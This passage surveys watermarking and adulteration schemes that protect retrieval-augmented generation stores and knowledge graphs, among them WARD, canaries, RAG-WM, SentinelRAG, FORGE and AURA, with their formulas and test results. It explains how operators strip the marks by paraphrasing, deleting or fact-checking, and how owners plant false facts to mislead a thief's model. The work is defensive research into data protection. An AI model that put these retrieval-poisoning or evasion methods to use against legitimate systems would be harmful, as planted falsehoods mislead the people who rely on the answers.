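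The canaries use one fixed list of green tokens, so replacing a word doesn't change the colour of the words after it. This makes the watermark harder to remove by editing. In WARD, a token's colour depends on the tokens before it, so replacing one word can also change the colour of the next few. But someone with enough watermarked text could probably work out a fixed list more easily.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues added a medical collection to a store of about 8 million web documents. They measured how often each method detected the collection at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent systems. With 12 questions, the canaries succeeded every time and WARD succeeded 79.2% of the time. With 10 questions about a collection of mathematical forum posts, the canaries again succeeded every time, but WARD succeeded 4.9% of the time. Mathematical text leaves little choice of wording, so rephrasing it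 adds few green tokens, whereas the owner can put as many as they like in an invented article.

Canaries are also easy to retrieve because nothing else in the store mentions their entities. The search found the right canary for all 500 test questions. Five canaries were enough for perfect detection when the owner asked 14 questions about each.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages WARD. Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran it with a green share of 0.5 instead of the 0.25 used in the original tests, which leaves less room for a surplus. Their threshold was also much looser than one in 32,000, so an owner preparing a public accusation would need more than 12 questions. Canaries are also false documents, and an operator who checks facts might notice that their entities do not exist, though public reference works are a poor guide to what should be in a private collection. The owner could build canaries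 around real entities to make them less conspicuous, but they would then be harder to retrieve.

### What paraphrasing does to the watermark

WARD's own robustness tests covered two defences an operator might use, the protective system prompt and a filter that stopped the model from repeating any run of ten tokens from the retrieved documents. WARD still reached full accuracy against the filter with 60 questions, because shorter phrases were enough to carry the signal.

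Neither defence rewrites the documents. Jovanović and colleagues mentioned that an operator could paraphrase documents before indexing them, or paraphrase the replies, but left testing this to future work. They argued that paraphrasing the documents would be impractical because the operator would not know which ones had a watermark and would have to rewrite them all, which might cost more than buying a licence.

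Liu, Cui and colleagues later tested the attack by having a language model completely rewrite the retrieved articles. Before the rewriting, WARD found the stolen documents in all ten runs with each of their four models. Afterward, it found them in four of ten runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in none with the other three models.

Kwok, Yang and colleagues tested both WARD and the canaries in *SENTINELRAG* (June 2026), which proposes a rival watermark made of invented facts. They paraphrased text with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, or used Google Translate to turn it into Chinese and back. The table gives the z-scores.

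| Watermark and data | No rewriting | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, medical | 3.40 | −0.44 | 0.46 |
| WARD, financial | 3.99 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| Canaries, medical | 2.84 | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Canaries, financial | 5.93 | −0.51 | 2.50 |
| Canaries, web search | 0.85 | −0.48 | 0.52 |
| Canaries, encyclopedia | 2.46 | 0.33 | 1.50 |

A score of −0.44 means the replies had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. About two-thirds of innocent systems would score higher. Kwok and colleagues counted a z of about 2.3 or more as a detection, so after rewriting, only the canaries' score of 2.50 on financial data qualified. That score is well below WARD's threshold of 4.

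WARD's scores were below 4 even before anyone paraphrased the text, whereas the earlier tests had perfect results. The cause of this difference is unclear. Newer models may reuse less wording from their sources, and the score also depends on how much text the owner collects. Both teams that tested paraphrasing were promoting their own watermarks, but they used different models and data and reached the same conclusion.

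An owner could try to compensate for a weaker signal by asking more questions, but the number needed grows quickly. If paraphrasing reduced the surplus from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, the owner would need 7,500 replies of 400 tokens instead of 75. The negative scores are no evidence that even a tenth of a point survived.

The argument from cost also looks weaker now. Qi and colleagues estimated that rewriting 517,000 emails would cost about $6,100, which could easily be less than a licence for a valuable collection. An operator can also rewrite only the few passages retrieved for each question, though this slows its answers. Some services may remove the watermark unintentionally by translating or condensing their sources.

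Word-level watermarks therefore work best for catching operators who index documents unaltered and don't try to hide it. Newer work has begun to use other signals, such as the embedding-space watermarks in *Rent-a-RAG* (2026).

Liu, Cui and colleagues keep the green tokens, add distinctive facts to each document, and flag a system if either signal appears. The facts survived the complete rewriting in every run. When the operator instead told the model to ignore documents with facts that seemed out of place, the facts alone identified only four to eight of ten guilty systems, but the green tokens identified the rest. Flagging a system on either signal makes it more likely that an innocent one will be flagged. The team tested the two evasions only separately, so an operator who used both might still escape detection.

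## Watermarks made of invented facts

A watermark made of invented facts works like the fake streets that mapmakers have long drawn to catch rivals who copy their maps. The owner adds false statements to the knowledge base, later asks a suspect service about them, and counts how many appear in its answers.

Watermarks made of invented facts survive paraphrasing because a useful paraphrase keeps the meaning. Suppose an entry in a medical database says which disease is treated by Xylophine-9, a drug that Kwok and colleagues made up. An operator can reword the entry or translate it into Chinese and back, but the drug and the disease have to stay, because a program that dropped such details would also ruin the genuine entries. The watermarked canaries of Liu, Zhao and colleagues also described invented entities, but their test counted green tokens in the replies, so it failed when the wording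 changed.

### RAG-WM: false relations between real things

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-WM*, built a watermark from false statements about real entities. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a sample of the documents and lists the entities and relations in them. The owner keeps the most common ones (100 entities and 20 relations in the main tests), because rare ones might attract attention.
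2. A secret key determines which entities and relations to combine into 50 false triples.
3. A language model writes up to five short texts for each triple. A trial RAG system then answers questions about the triple, and the model rewrites any text that fails to produce the false relation. The owner appends each finished text to the existing document that best matches the probe query.
4. To test a suspect service, the owner asks "What is the relationship between A and B?" for 30 of the triples. Another language model checks each reply for the false relation.

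The second step uses HMAC, a function that turns a text and a secret key into a very large number that looks random. Each entity determines the next one, and each pair of entities determines its relation:

position of next entity = HMAC(key, current entity) mod 100

position of relation = HMAC(key, entity 1, entity 2) mod 20

Here "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100, which gives a position in the list of 100 entities. The same key always produces the same triples, and nobody can predict them without it. The key also prevents an owner from finding mistakes in a rival's answers and then claiming them as a watermark.

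Lv and colleagues tested the method on five stores with four older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2. Stolen copies repeated 17 to 27 of the 30 false relations, and systems without the marked data repeated none. On average, 97.9% of ordinary answers stayed the same. Appending the texts to related documents helped most in large stores. In MS-MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, stolen copies repeated 18 to 23 false relations with appended texts, but only 7 or 8 when the owner added the texts as separate documents.

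The drawback is that customers who ask about real entities may retrieve invented facts about them. When Kwok and colleagues ran RAG-WM, one of its texts stated that vitamin D needs Harbin, a Chinese city, to become active, and another that poverty requires a $300,000 house. A less absurd error could do more harm because a customer might believe it.

### SentinelRAG: invented things

Kwok and colleagues designed SentinelRAG to keep the false statements away from ordinary users. A language model studies triples from the owner's documents and writes a pool of 500 new ones in the same style, about things that do not exist. The owner then calculates a number for each triple:

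rank number = H(triple ‖ key)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins the triple and the secret key end to end. The owner sorts the pool by these numbers and keeps the top 50. A language model expands each selected triple into a passage that matches the tone and length of the real documents, and the owner adds the passages to the store.

One such passage describes the "Cognate-Array Processor 7", an imaginary chip made on an imaginary "CFET-38 silicon carbide platform". The probe query is a question about the chip's fabrication node. Hardly anyone else would ask it, and a system without the passage has no good way to guess the answer.

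The language model does not always invent such distinctive names. One medical passage is about "therapeutic agent Q", and the probe query for it is what improved certain measurements of brain connections compared with untreated controls. Real studies could also answer that question. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously check whether the invented entities match real ones, and suggest searching the web or a knowledge graph for each name.

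### How many hits are enough

An innocent system will occasionally give a matching answer by luck. If this happens with probability *p*₀ for each probe, a binomial test gives the chance of at least *m* hits in *n* probes. The formula is the same as for CanaryRAG's false alarms:

P(*X* ≥ *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*₀ⁱ · (1 − *p*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *m* to *n*

Here *X* is the number of lucky hits. At the 1% level, the owner accuses the operator only if this chance is below 1%. Kwok and colleagues assumed a *p*₀ of 0.02 for SentinelRAG and 0.30 for RAG-WM. With ten probes, the formula gives:

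| Hits, at least | Chance if *p*₀ = 0.02 | Chance if *p*₀ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 62% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 35% |
| 7 | Almost zero | 1.06% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 0.16% |

SentinelRAG therefore needs three hits, while RAG-WM needs eight, because seven narrowly miss the limit. Under the stricter standard that Jovanović and colleagues set for WARD, about one false accusation in 32,000 tests, an owner would need four hits with SentinelRAG and all ten with RAG-WM.

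These assumed rates come from measurements by Kwok and colleagues, who sent 200 probe queries to systems without any marked data, for each of four stores and four models. The table shows the lowest and highest false detection rates across the models.

| Store | RAG-WM (%) | SentinelRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.5 to 7.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Financial | 1.5 to 29.0 | 0.0 |
| Web search | 1.0 to 12.0 | 1.0 |
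| Encyclopedia | 0.0 to 1.5 | 0.0 |

RAG-WM's real entities often appear together in genuine documents, so a model that has to name a relation between them may guess the false one. The 29% came from GPT-5-mini, while Gemini-3-Flash produced 1.5% on the same financial store.

Assuming a rate of 0.30 for every store makes RAG-WM look worse than necessary. Its rate on the encyclopedia store never exceeded 0.015, so an owner could reasonably assume 0.02 and accept three hits. Owners rarely know which model a suspect service uses, so they have good reason to assume the worst rate for their store.

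Lv and colleagues used a much looser test. They accepted three hits in 30 probes as proof, assuming that an innocent system would name the right relation at most once in 100 probes because a typical store contains more than 100 relations. Their own innocent systems produced no hits. However, the watermark used only 20 common relations. A model that guessed among those 20 at random would be right 5% of the time and would reach three hits in about 19% of tests. At the 29% rate that Kwok and colleagues measured, an innocent system would reach three hits in 99.7% of tests. An owner should measure the chance rate on innocent systems with similar documents before accusing anyone.

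SentinelRAG's false detection rate is also an estimate, but the test can tolerate some error in it. When Kwok and colleagues built the whole system from very small models, the rate reached 3%. At that rate, three hits in ten would occur by chance only about once in 360 tests.

The formula assumes that the probes are independent, so each one has to concern a different invented fact. Even then, a model that tends to confirm whatever a question implies could make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Checking more services also raises the chance of a false accusation. An owner who checks 100 innocent companies, with a 1% risk of error for each, should expect to accuse one of them.

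A low chance rate also reduces the number of queries needed, and queries cost money and may alert the operator. SentinelRAG identified more than 99% of stolen copies with four probes. RAG-WM could not identify any with two, because an innocent system would get both right 9% of the time. With GPT-5-mini, RAG-WM identified 80.7% using six probes and 98.0% using ten.

### Effects on ordinary answers

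The marks can also affect the owner's paying customers, who search the same store. Kwok and colleagues put 50 marks in a store of only 1,000 documents and compared the top five passages retrieved for each ordinary question before and after marking. SentinelRAG changed these passages for about 10% of questions, and RAG-WM changed them for more than 80%. The effect shrinks as the store grows. In a full medical store of 3,633 documents, SentinelRAG changed the passages for 4.6% of questions and the meaning of the answer for 1.0%. In five other collections, including legal texts and computer code, it changed at most 0.2% of answers.

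Lv and colleagues reported milder effects for RAG-WM. On the same medical store, the retrieved passage was unchanged for 89.2% of questions and the answer was unchanged for 96.9%. Their system retrieved one passage per question instead of five, so a false text had fewer places to appear.

The false relations did more damage on tasks that combine several facts. On DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting or comparing on the retrieved text, the system answered 28.4% correctly without a watermark. SentinelRAG left this unchanged, while RAG-WM reduced it to 26.0%, a relative loss of 8.5%. On MultiHop-RAG, whose questions draw on several documents, the relative loss was 0.8% with SentinelRAG and 5.3% with RAG-WM.

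Kwok and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to judge the planted texts. It rated 85% of RAG-WM's texts as contrary to common knowledge and 14% as likely to mislead someone who acted on them. For SentinelRAG, the figures were 11% and 6%, about the same as for the stores' original documents. These comparisons all come from SentinelRAG's developers, but the results follow fairly directly from the designs, since a false statement about vitamin D will reach people who ask about vitamin D.

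### What happens when an operator tries to remove the marks

Kwok and colleagues tested both methods against the rewriting that had defeated the word-level watermarks. The table gives the number of hits in 50 probes.

| Store | RAG-WM: original / paraphrased / translated and back | SentinelRAG: original / paraphrased / translated and back |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 45 / 44 / 44 | 47 / 45 / 45 |
| Financial | 50 / 50 / 45 | 49 / 47 / 45 |
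| Web search | 48 / 48 / 43 | 39 / 26 / 28 |
| Encyclopedia | 50 / 45 / 39 | 46 / 35 / 33 |

Both watermarks passed every test. With 50 probes and the assumed chance rates, SentinelRAG needs five hits to pass and RAG-WM needs 24. RAG-WM kept more of its hits on the web and encyclopedia stores, but SentinelRAG gives the owner stronger evidence because an innocent system would almost never produce 26 hits.

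Lv and colleagues combined several attacks on RAG-WM. They added 1,000 misleading texts to the store, retrieved ten passages per question, paraphrased them and deleted sentences that seemed irrelevant. Between 7 and 12 of 30 false relations survived. That is enough to pass their test, but on the financial store, where the chance rate is 0.30, 30 probes of an innocent system would produce nine hits on average, so the same result there would not prove theft.

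An operator can also try to find and delete the invented documents. Software that looks for unusual embeddings or unnatural text caught at most 14% of SentinelRAG's passages when it was set to flag 5% of the real ones. Searching for documents that are rarely retrieved works better, because ordinary questions rarely retrieve the marks. Kwok and colleagues ran every question available for each store and deleted all documents that never appeared in the top five results. This left one mark in the web store, none in the encyclopedia store and three in the financial store, all too few for detection, but it also deleted 87.2%, 95.6% and 60.1% of the real documents in those stores, respectively. A milder version, which kept anything in the top 50, left at least five marks in every store.

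Kwok and colleagues count the deleted documents as a loss to the thief. That probably overstates the loss, because a document that half a million questions never retrieved contributed to none of the answers. A much smaller store might be acceptable to a thief who serves mostly routine questions, but not to one who wants the rare material that makes a specialist collection valuable.

Kwok and colleagues also derived a minimum loss for any thief who deletes documents according to some measurable feature, such as how natural the text looks. To bring 50 marks below the threshold of five, the thief has to delete at least 46, or 92%. Therefore:

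share of real documents lost ≥ 0.92 − δ

Here δ is the largest gap that a deletion rule based on this feature can produce between the share of invented documents it deletes and the share of real ones. If the two groups look alike, δ is near zero and the thief loses almost all the real documents. The worst reported case is a δ of 0.606 in the financial store, for a rule that deletes documents whose embeddings are far from those that ordinary questions retrieve. The formula predicts a loss of at least 31.4% of the real documents, and the attack deleted 36.7% of them and left three marks in place.

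Another of their tests casts doubt on their low value for δ. They linked names that appear in the same document, then deleted documents whose names had no link to the names in commonly retrieved documents. In the web store, this removed 38 of the 50 marks but only 7.4% of the real documents. The gap is about 69 percentage points, but they report a δ of 8 points for this feature. With a δ of 69 points, the guaranteed loss falls from about 84% to 23%. The 12 remaining marks were enough for detection, but paraphrasing removed a third of the hits in this store. A thief who combined deletion with paraphrasing might come close to the threshold of five.

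Checking facts against the web removes watermarks more thoroughly, but it also does more harm to ordinary use. Kwok and colleagues gave an AI agent a search tool and told it to ignore anything in the store that it could not confirm. No marks survived in the encyclopedia store, but the agent refused 72% of ordinary questions. In the other three stores, 7 to 15 marks survived and the agent refused 42% to 52% of questions. These stores are public collections, so a better search tool might have confirmed more of their contents, but any tool would be able to confirm less in a truly private store.

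A thief who takes only part of the store takes only some of the marks. With 50 marks, a thief who takes 10% of the documents gets five marks on average. Kwok and colleagues calculate that detection is 99% reliable once the thief has taken about 23% of the documents, whatever the size of the store. When the thief took 10%, the watermark still worked on three of the four stores.

### Marking a knowledge graph

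Both methods begin with triples, which an owner could add directly to a knowledge graph. The tests used document stores instead. In the closest test, Lv and colleagues extracted a graph from the marked medical store and kept only its best-connected entities. With a fifth of the entities left, the system matched only 25% of its original answers, but they still detected 22 of 30 false relations. RAG-WM uses common entities, which would be among the last deleted if a thief pruned the graph this way.

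SentinelRAG would probably work less well on data stored as a graph. Its invented entities have no links to real ones, so a thief could find them by looking for small disconnected groups of nodes, much as in the test on the web store. The owner could add links to popular nodes, but customers' searches would then follow those links to the false facts.

### Marks in reasoning, wording and images

Some owners will not accept any wrong answers. *Towards Copyright Protection for Knowledge Bases of Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the mark in the reasoning instead. Its method, RAG©, uses two explanations that lead to the same correct answer. One might date an event by a king's reign and the other by a treaty. The owner stores both and rewrites one so that the search retrieves it only when the question includes a secret phrase. The owner then asks each question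 with and without the phrase and uses a paired statistical test to check whether the phrase brings out the chosen explanation.

With 100 questions per store, the chosen explanation appeared 73% to 92% of the time. The answers to the marked questions were wrong in 9% to 22% of cases, compared with 78% to 93% for watermarks that deliberately cause errors. Rephrasing the question before the search reduced the success rate to 38% to 65%, since it can remove the secret phrase. The method also needs a service that shows its reasoning, because short answers alone would leave the owner little to compare.

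The two-layer scheme of Liu, Cui and colleagues combines green tokens with facts taken from other material on similar subjects. A language model selects facts that fit the document but remain distinctive. Adding the facts lowered GPT-4.1's rating of the text's quality only slightly, from 8.87 to 8.81 out of 10. Adding green tokens as well lowered it to 8.57.

However, an innocent system answered about 53% of the questions about these facts, and a guilty one answered 88%. The threshold was about 86%, so the guilty system only narrowly passed it. SentinelRAG's invented names leave a far wider gap. Because either signal is enough for an accusation, a 0.5% risk of error for each adds up to about 1%.

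A conventional image watermark hides tiny changes in the pixels, which are lost when a model describes the picture in words. In *Safeguarding Multimodal Knowledge Copyright in the RAG-as-a-Service Environment*, Chen, Lou and Wang (2026) instead propose AQUA, which adds synthetic pictures that a text question can retrieve. Some contain invented acronyms, and the owner asks the service what an acronym stands for. Others show objects in a particular arrangement, and the owner asks where one object is. *ImageSentinel* (2025) protects collections used to generate new pictures. Its synthetic images are tied to random strings of characters, and the owner checks whether a request containing such a string produces a picture like the planted one.

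### What a positive test proves

As with WARD, a positive test is good evidence that the marked content is in the system, but it doesn't show how the content got there. The operator may have bought it from the thief. If the marked documents were ever public, the language model might have learned the invented facts in training, and the operator's knowledge base might not contain them.

Giving each customer a copy with its own key can narrow down the source of a leak. Kwok and colleagues suggest doing this with different selections from the same pool of invented facts. But if two customers each receive 50 of the same 500 facts at random, they will share about five. Five hits in 50 probes is enough for a positive test, so the owner could easily blame the wrong customer. A much larger pool, or selections that do not overlap, would prevent this.

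The owner must also prove that the key and the list of facts existed before the test. A keyed hash alone does not prove this, because a dishonest owner could try thousands of keys until one selected statements that a rival's service happens to make. A dated copy of the key and the full list, held by a third party, would rule this out. The dated copy would also help if a thief added a second watermark and claimed to own the store. Lv and colleagues argue that the real owner could win this dispute by producing a copy of the store with only one watermark, which the thief cannot do without removing the original mark.

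Proving the case uses up some of the marks, because once the owner reveals the invented facts in public, every operator with a copy can delete them. Ten probes expose a fifth of SentinelRAG's 50 marks, so an owner who expects several disputes should keep some back.

These watermarks only work if the owner can query the system, so they don't protect against private use. Wang and colleagues consider RAG-WM more robust than word-level watermarks, but object that it, too, can only identify a theft after it has happened.

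## How adulteration makes a stolen knowledge graph unreliable

If a thief uses a stolen knowledge graph privately, the owner cannot probe the system that runs on it. Wang and colleagues imagine a rival that takes a drug company's graph of compounds, genes and diseases, connects it to a language model and uses it for its own research. The rival also picks its own search program and model, so any refusals, filters or query limits that the owner built into the original system no longer apply.

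The owner may also learn of the theft very late. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen et al., 2021) cites a finding by researchers at the security company Symantec that attacks through previously unknown software flaws went undiscovered for 312 days on average. The owner can add false data to the graph before anyone steals it, so that any stolen copy is unreliable from the start.

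### Decoy documents

The idea of using fake data against thieves is much older than RAG. *Randomized Generation of Adversary-Aware Fake Knowledge Graphs to Combat Intellectual Property Theft* (Kang, Molinaro and colleagues, 2021) mentions that the music industry used fake recordings of terrible music in the early 2000s to deter illegal downloads. Security teams also plant honeyfiles, with names such as "passwords.txt", that alert them when opened. Later, *HoneyCode* (2021) generated whole software projects that contain no real intellectual property, and *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) described research on fake records for decoy databases.

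A honeyfile is most useful while the intruder is still in the network. In *FORGE*, Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues (2019) assumed instead that the theft would succeed and tried to make the stolen files hard to use. Their system creates several fake versions of each technical document by swapping some of its important concepts for related ones from an ontology, a formal map of a field's terms. It stores the fakes with the real document. A thief then has to read every version closely to find the real one, and may still be unsure.

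Good ontologies are rare and expensive to build, so Abdibayev and colleagues designed a successor, WE-FORGE, that doesn't need one. It works in three steps:

1. It learns an embedding for each word from a large collection of documents, such as 10,000 patents, and sorts the words into clusters. Any word in the same cluster as the original is a possible replacement.
2. It scores the importance of each noun in the document.
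3. It chooses the nouns and their replacements together, because there is no point in selecting an important word that has no believable substitute. The replacements must differ enough from the originals to make the document wrong, and the fakes should not all change the same words.

The importance score is a standard measure from search engines:

importance = times the word appears in the document × log(documents in the collection / documents that contain the word)

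A word therefore scores highly if it is common in this document and rare elsewhere. In the tests, WE-FORGE replaced nouns that ranked roughly between the 65th and 95th percentiles. It didn't replace the highest-scoring nouns because changing them could reveal that the document was fake. V.S. Subrahmanian, who worked on both systems, said in Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better ‘Canary Trap’* (2021) that the fakes are "sufficiently similar to the original to be plausible, but sufficiently different to be incorrect".

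Abdibayev and colleagues hid each of 20 real patents among 12 fakes and asked people to pick the real one. Guessing would succeed 7.7% of the time. For computer science patents, paid online workers were right on their first choice 23% of the time, and graduate students in the subject 31%. For chemistry patents, where half the fakes came from FORGE, online workers were right about 12% of the time. Most readers were fooled, but the students did four times better than chance after spending about a minute and a half on each document, and a thief with a valuable patent at stake would spend longer.

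Some of the fakes also contained clumsy errors, because WE-FORGE replaces single nouns without considering the words around them. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception*, show it changing "non-negative matrix factorization" to "non-negative matrix orthonormal". Their system blanks out whole phrases and has a language model fill the gaps, lowering the scores of the original words so that the model is less likely to put them back. It leaves the title and first sentence unchanged, since a thief might skip a document that was obviously on the wrong subject.

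### Fake graphs and a key to identify the real one

Kang and colleagues applied the same approach to knowledge graphs and assumed that the thief knows exactly how the owner made the fakes. A thief with this knowledge can easily defeat careless methods. Suppose the owner starts with a graph of ten triples and makes one fake by deleting a triple and another by adding one. The thief finds graphs with nine, ten and eleven triples, and knows that each fake is one change away from the original. The smallest and largest graphs differ by two changes, so neither can be the original, and the thief concludes that it is the graph with ten triples.

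To prevent this, the owner needs a set of graphs in which any member could equally well have been the original. Kang and colleagues measure the distance between two graphs, *K* and *K′*, by the share of triples they don't have in common:

distance = 1 − |*K* ∩ *K′*| / |*K* ∪ *K′*|

The algorithm sorts candidate graphs into separate groups so that any two graphs in a group are neither too similar nor too different. It then picks the fakes at random from the group that contains the real graph. The algorithm would have been just as likely to produce the same set if the owner had started from one of the fakes, so knowing how it works doesn't help the thief identify the real graph.

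Ten people with engineering degrees tried to identify the real knowledge graph in 66 sets, each with one real graph and nine fakes. Their first choice was wrong 86.8% of the time, close to the 90% expected from guessing. The graphs were tiny, with about 16 nodes and 10 edges each, so that people could study them. Storing nine fakes alongside a real graph with millions of triples would take ten times the storage of the real graph alone.

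The owner's staff also need to know which copy is real. Chakraborty and colleagues had already solved this for documents by putting a message authentication code in every version, real or fake. Only software with the secret key can use the codes to identify the real document.

A key also lets the owner mix false facts into the real graph. When the fakes are separate copies, a thief who guesses which copy is real has a completely clean graph, but in a mixed graph the thief has to judge each fact separately. To use the mixed graph, the owner needs a fast way to remove the false facts from every search result, which the key provides.

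Wang and colleagues developed this approach for GraphRAG in January 2026 and called it AURA (Active Utility Reduction via Adulteration). They call the false facts adulterants. Kang and colleagues were already trying to make stolen graphs harder to use in 2021, although Wang and colleagues describe themselves as the first to address the private use of stolen knowledge graphs. AURA adds a mix of real and false facts and a filter that separates them during each query.

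### Choosing which nodes to target

Every false fact makes the graph larger and searches slower, so AURA looks for a small set of nodes from which it can affect the whole graph. Choosing the nodes with the most links is not enough, since they might all be in one part of the graph. AURA instead looks for a minimum vertex cover, which is the smallest set of nodes *C* that touches every edge:

minimise |*C*|, where for every edge (*u*, *v*), *u* ∈ *C* or *v* ∈ *C*

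An exact solver can find this set for graphs of up to about 150,000 nodes. At that size it took 56 minutes in tests, and at 180,000 nodes it failed to find a solution in a reasonable time. For larger graphs AURA uses a shortcut called the Malatya algorithm, which gives each node *u* a score:

MC(*u*) = Σ deg(*u*) / deg(*v*), summed over every neighbour *v* of *u*

Here deg is the number of edges a node has. Suppose the film *Titanic* is linked to four other nodes (its director, an actor, a genre and a year) and these have no other links. *Titanic* scores 4/1 for each of its four neighbours, 16 in total. Each neighbour scores 1/4, or 0.25. The algorithm selects the node with the highest score, removes it and its edges, recalculates the scores and repeats until no edges are left. In this graph it stops after selecting *Titanic*, because removing that node removes all four edges.

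In a test graph with 1.76 million nodes, the algorithm selected 19,924, or about 1.1%. Five other shortcuts selected between 20,143 and 20,168, so an owner would lose little by using one instead.

### Writing false edges and false nodes

AURA creates two kinds of adulterant for each selected node, because a search can reach the node in two ways. The question "Who directed Titanic?" starts at Titanic and follows its edges. For questions like this, AURA adds a false edge:

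(Titanic, directed by, Martin Scorsese)

It gets the name from a link prediction model, a program that people normally use to fill gaps in a graph by guessing which missing facts are true. One such model, TransE, represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers and scores a triple by:

score(*h*, *r*, *t*) = −‖*h* + *r* − *t*‖

The model learns numbers that make this score high for true triples. Adding the numbers for "directed by" to those for Titanic should therefore give numbers close to James Cameron's, with other plausible directors nearby. AURA takes the model's best matches, removes Cameron, and makes a candidate edge from each of the top remaining names. It does the same for Titanic's other relations.

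The rule removes only the answer in the triple that AURA is working from, so if a film has two directors or three genres, a supposedly false edge may be true. Such an edge would be harmless to the owner but would not mislead the thief.

The question "Which films did James Cameron direct?" starts at Cameron and should lead to Titanic. For this kind of question, AURA asks a language model for names of the same type as "Titanic" but with quite different meanings, and turns each name into a false node. In Wang and colleagues' example, this produces:

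(Sinking of the Lusitania, directed by, James Cameron)

The false node *v′* copies every relation of the original node *v*:

new triples = {(*v′*, *r*, *t*) for every (*v*, *r*, *t*)} ∪ {(*h*, *r*, *v′*) for every (*h*, *r*, *v*)}

In the four-link example, the false film therefore also gets Titanic's actor, genre and year. Copying these links gives it a normal number and mix of links, although a thief could search for pairs of nodes with nearly identical neighbours. Copying also lets one false node affect many questions. If the year 1997 is selected, a false copy named "2005" becomes a second release year for every film from 1997.

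Some of these names are less convincing than others. In another test graph, the false copy of "Jamaican Canadian people" was "Welsh settlement of Argentina", which the graph listed as speaking Jamaican English.

### Keeping the candidate that changes answers most

A plausible false fact may still have no effect on what a language model writes. AURA tests each candidate by having a GraphRAG system answer questions with and without it, and compares the answers using the Semantic Deviation Score:

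SDS(*c*, *q*) = ‖E(S(*q*, *G*)) − E(S(*q*, *G* ∪ {*c*}))‖

S(*q*, *G*) is the system's answer to question *q* from the original graph *G*, and *c* is the candidate. E turns an answer into an embedding, so the score measures how much the candidate changes the answer's meaning. For each selected node, AURA averages this score over a set of questions and keeps the candidate with the highest average, though an owner can choose to keep more than one. The questions may come from an existing test or a language model. This stage takes a lot of computation because the system must answer the questions again for every candidate.

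For "Who directed Titanic?", the clean answer is James Cameron. The score is high if the Scorsese edge makes the model answer Scorsese instead, and close to zero if the model still answers Cameron. The model could easily still answer Cameron, since most language models learned who directed Titanic during training. Wang and colleagues expect adulterants to work better in private graphs, because the thief's model has not already learned the facts in them.

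The score measures how much an answer changes, not whether it becomes wrong. A candidate that makes the model refuse to answer could score higher than one that makes it give a believable wrong name, even though the wrong name might do the thief more harm.

### Removing the adulterants with a key

AURA attaches an encrypted flag to every node and edge, real or false, under an ordinary label such as "remark". For an item *x* and the owner's secret key *K*:

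flag(*x*) = Encrypt(*K*, τ(*x*)), where τ(*x*) = 1 if *x* is an adulterant and 0 if it is real

The authorised system searches the adulterated graph as usual and decrypts the flags on the results before passing anything to the language model. It checks nodes first and discards everything that comes from a false one. It then checks the edges of the nodes that remain. If the owner kept both of the Titanic adulterants, the flags would be:

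| Triple | Flag on the film's node | Flag on the edge | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Titanic, directed by, James Cameron) | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| (Titanic, directed by, Martin Scorsese) | 0 | 1 | Discard |
| (Sinking of the Lusitania, directed by, James Cameron) | 1 | Not checked | Discard |

The thief's system cannot read the flags, so it gives the model all three triples.

The filter can restore exactly the original results only if the search returns everything relevant, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests. With top-k retrieval, adulterants could push real facts out of the results before the filter runs, as forbidden documents do in a shared index.

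A flag has only two possible values, so if the software always encrypted the same value in the same way, all the real items would have one code and all the false ones another, and a thief could easily separate them. The software must therefore add a new random value each time it encrypts a flag. Wang and colleagues' security proof assumes this randomness, but they specify only the AES cipher, which doesn't provide it unless the software uses a suitable mode.

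The proof also covers only the flags. A thief who cannot decrypt the flag on the Scorsese edge can still look up who directed Titanic. A flag contains only a 0 or a 1, so it is not tied to a particular fact. An intruder who can write to the database could copy a real triple's flags onto a planted one, and the filter would accept it.

### What AURA assumes about the thief

Wang and colleagues assume that the thief has the whole graph, may suspect that it contains false facts, and can run standard software to find them. The thief may also know how AURA works, but has neither the key nor a team of experts who could check the graph.

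The key is safer than it would be with ordinary disk encryption, because the database never needs it. The assistant's software decrypts the flags after the search, so someone who steals a backup or exploits an injection flaw like the one in McKinsey's Lilli gets the encrypted flags but not the key. An intruder who controls the server that runs the assistant could take both the flags and the key.

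A dishonest employee doesn't need the key to get clean facts, because the assistant filters its answers for every authorised user. Wang and colleagues consider this a low risk. They expect companies to keep such systems internal and to notice the large number of queries that copying a graph would require.

They argue that any expert able to check a drug company's graph could build a similar one, and so would have no reason to steal it. This is questionable, since checking a fact often takes much less work than discovering it. A rival drug company's biologists would not have to check the whole graph. They could use it to pick out promising compounds and test only those, although the adulterants would still lead to some failed experiments.

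## How well adulteration works and what it costs

To measure how much worse a thief's answers would be, Wang and colleagues adulterated four public knowledge graphs with AURA and ran GraphRAG systems on them without the key.

| Graph | Contents | True triples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | Films | 134,741 | 15,000 |
| WebQSP | Part of Freebase, a general knowledge graph | 5,787,473 | 4,737 |
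| FB15k-237 | A smaller part of Freebase | 310,116 | 5,000 |
| HotpotQA | Facts that a language model extracted from Wikipedia | 413,921 | 7,405 |

Their main measure, the harmfulness score, covers only the questions that a system answered correctly from the clean graph:

harmfulness score = answers spoiled by the adulterants / answers that were correct before

The table gives this score as a percentage for each of the four models they tested.

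| Model | MetaQA | WebQSP | FB15k-237 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.5 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.2 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 95.3 |
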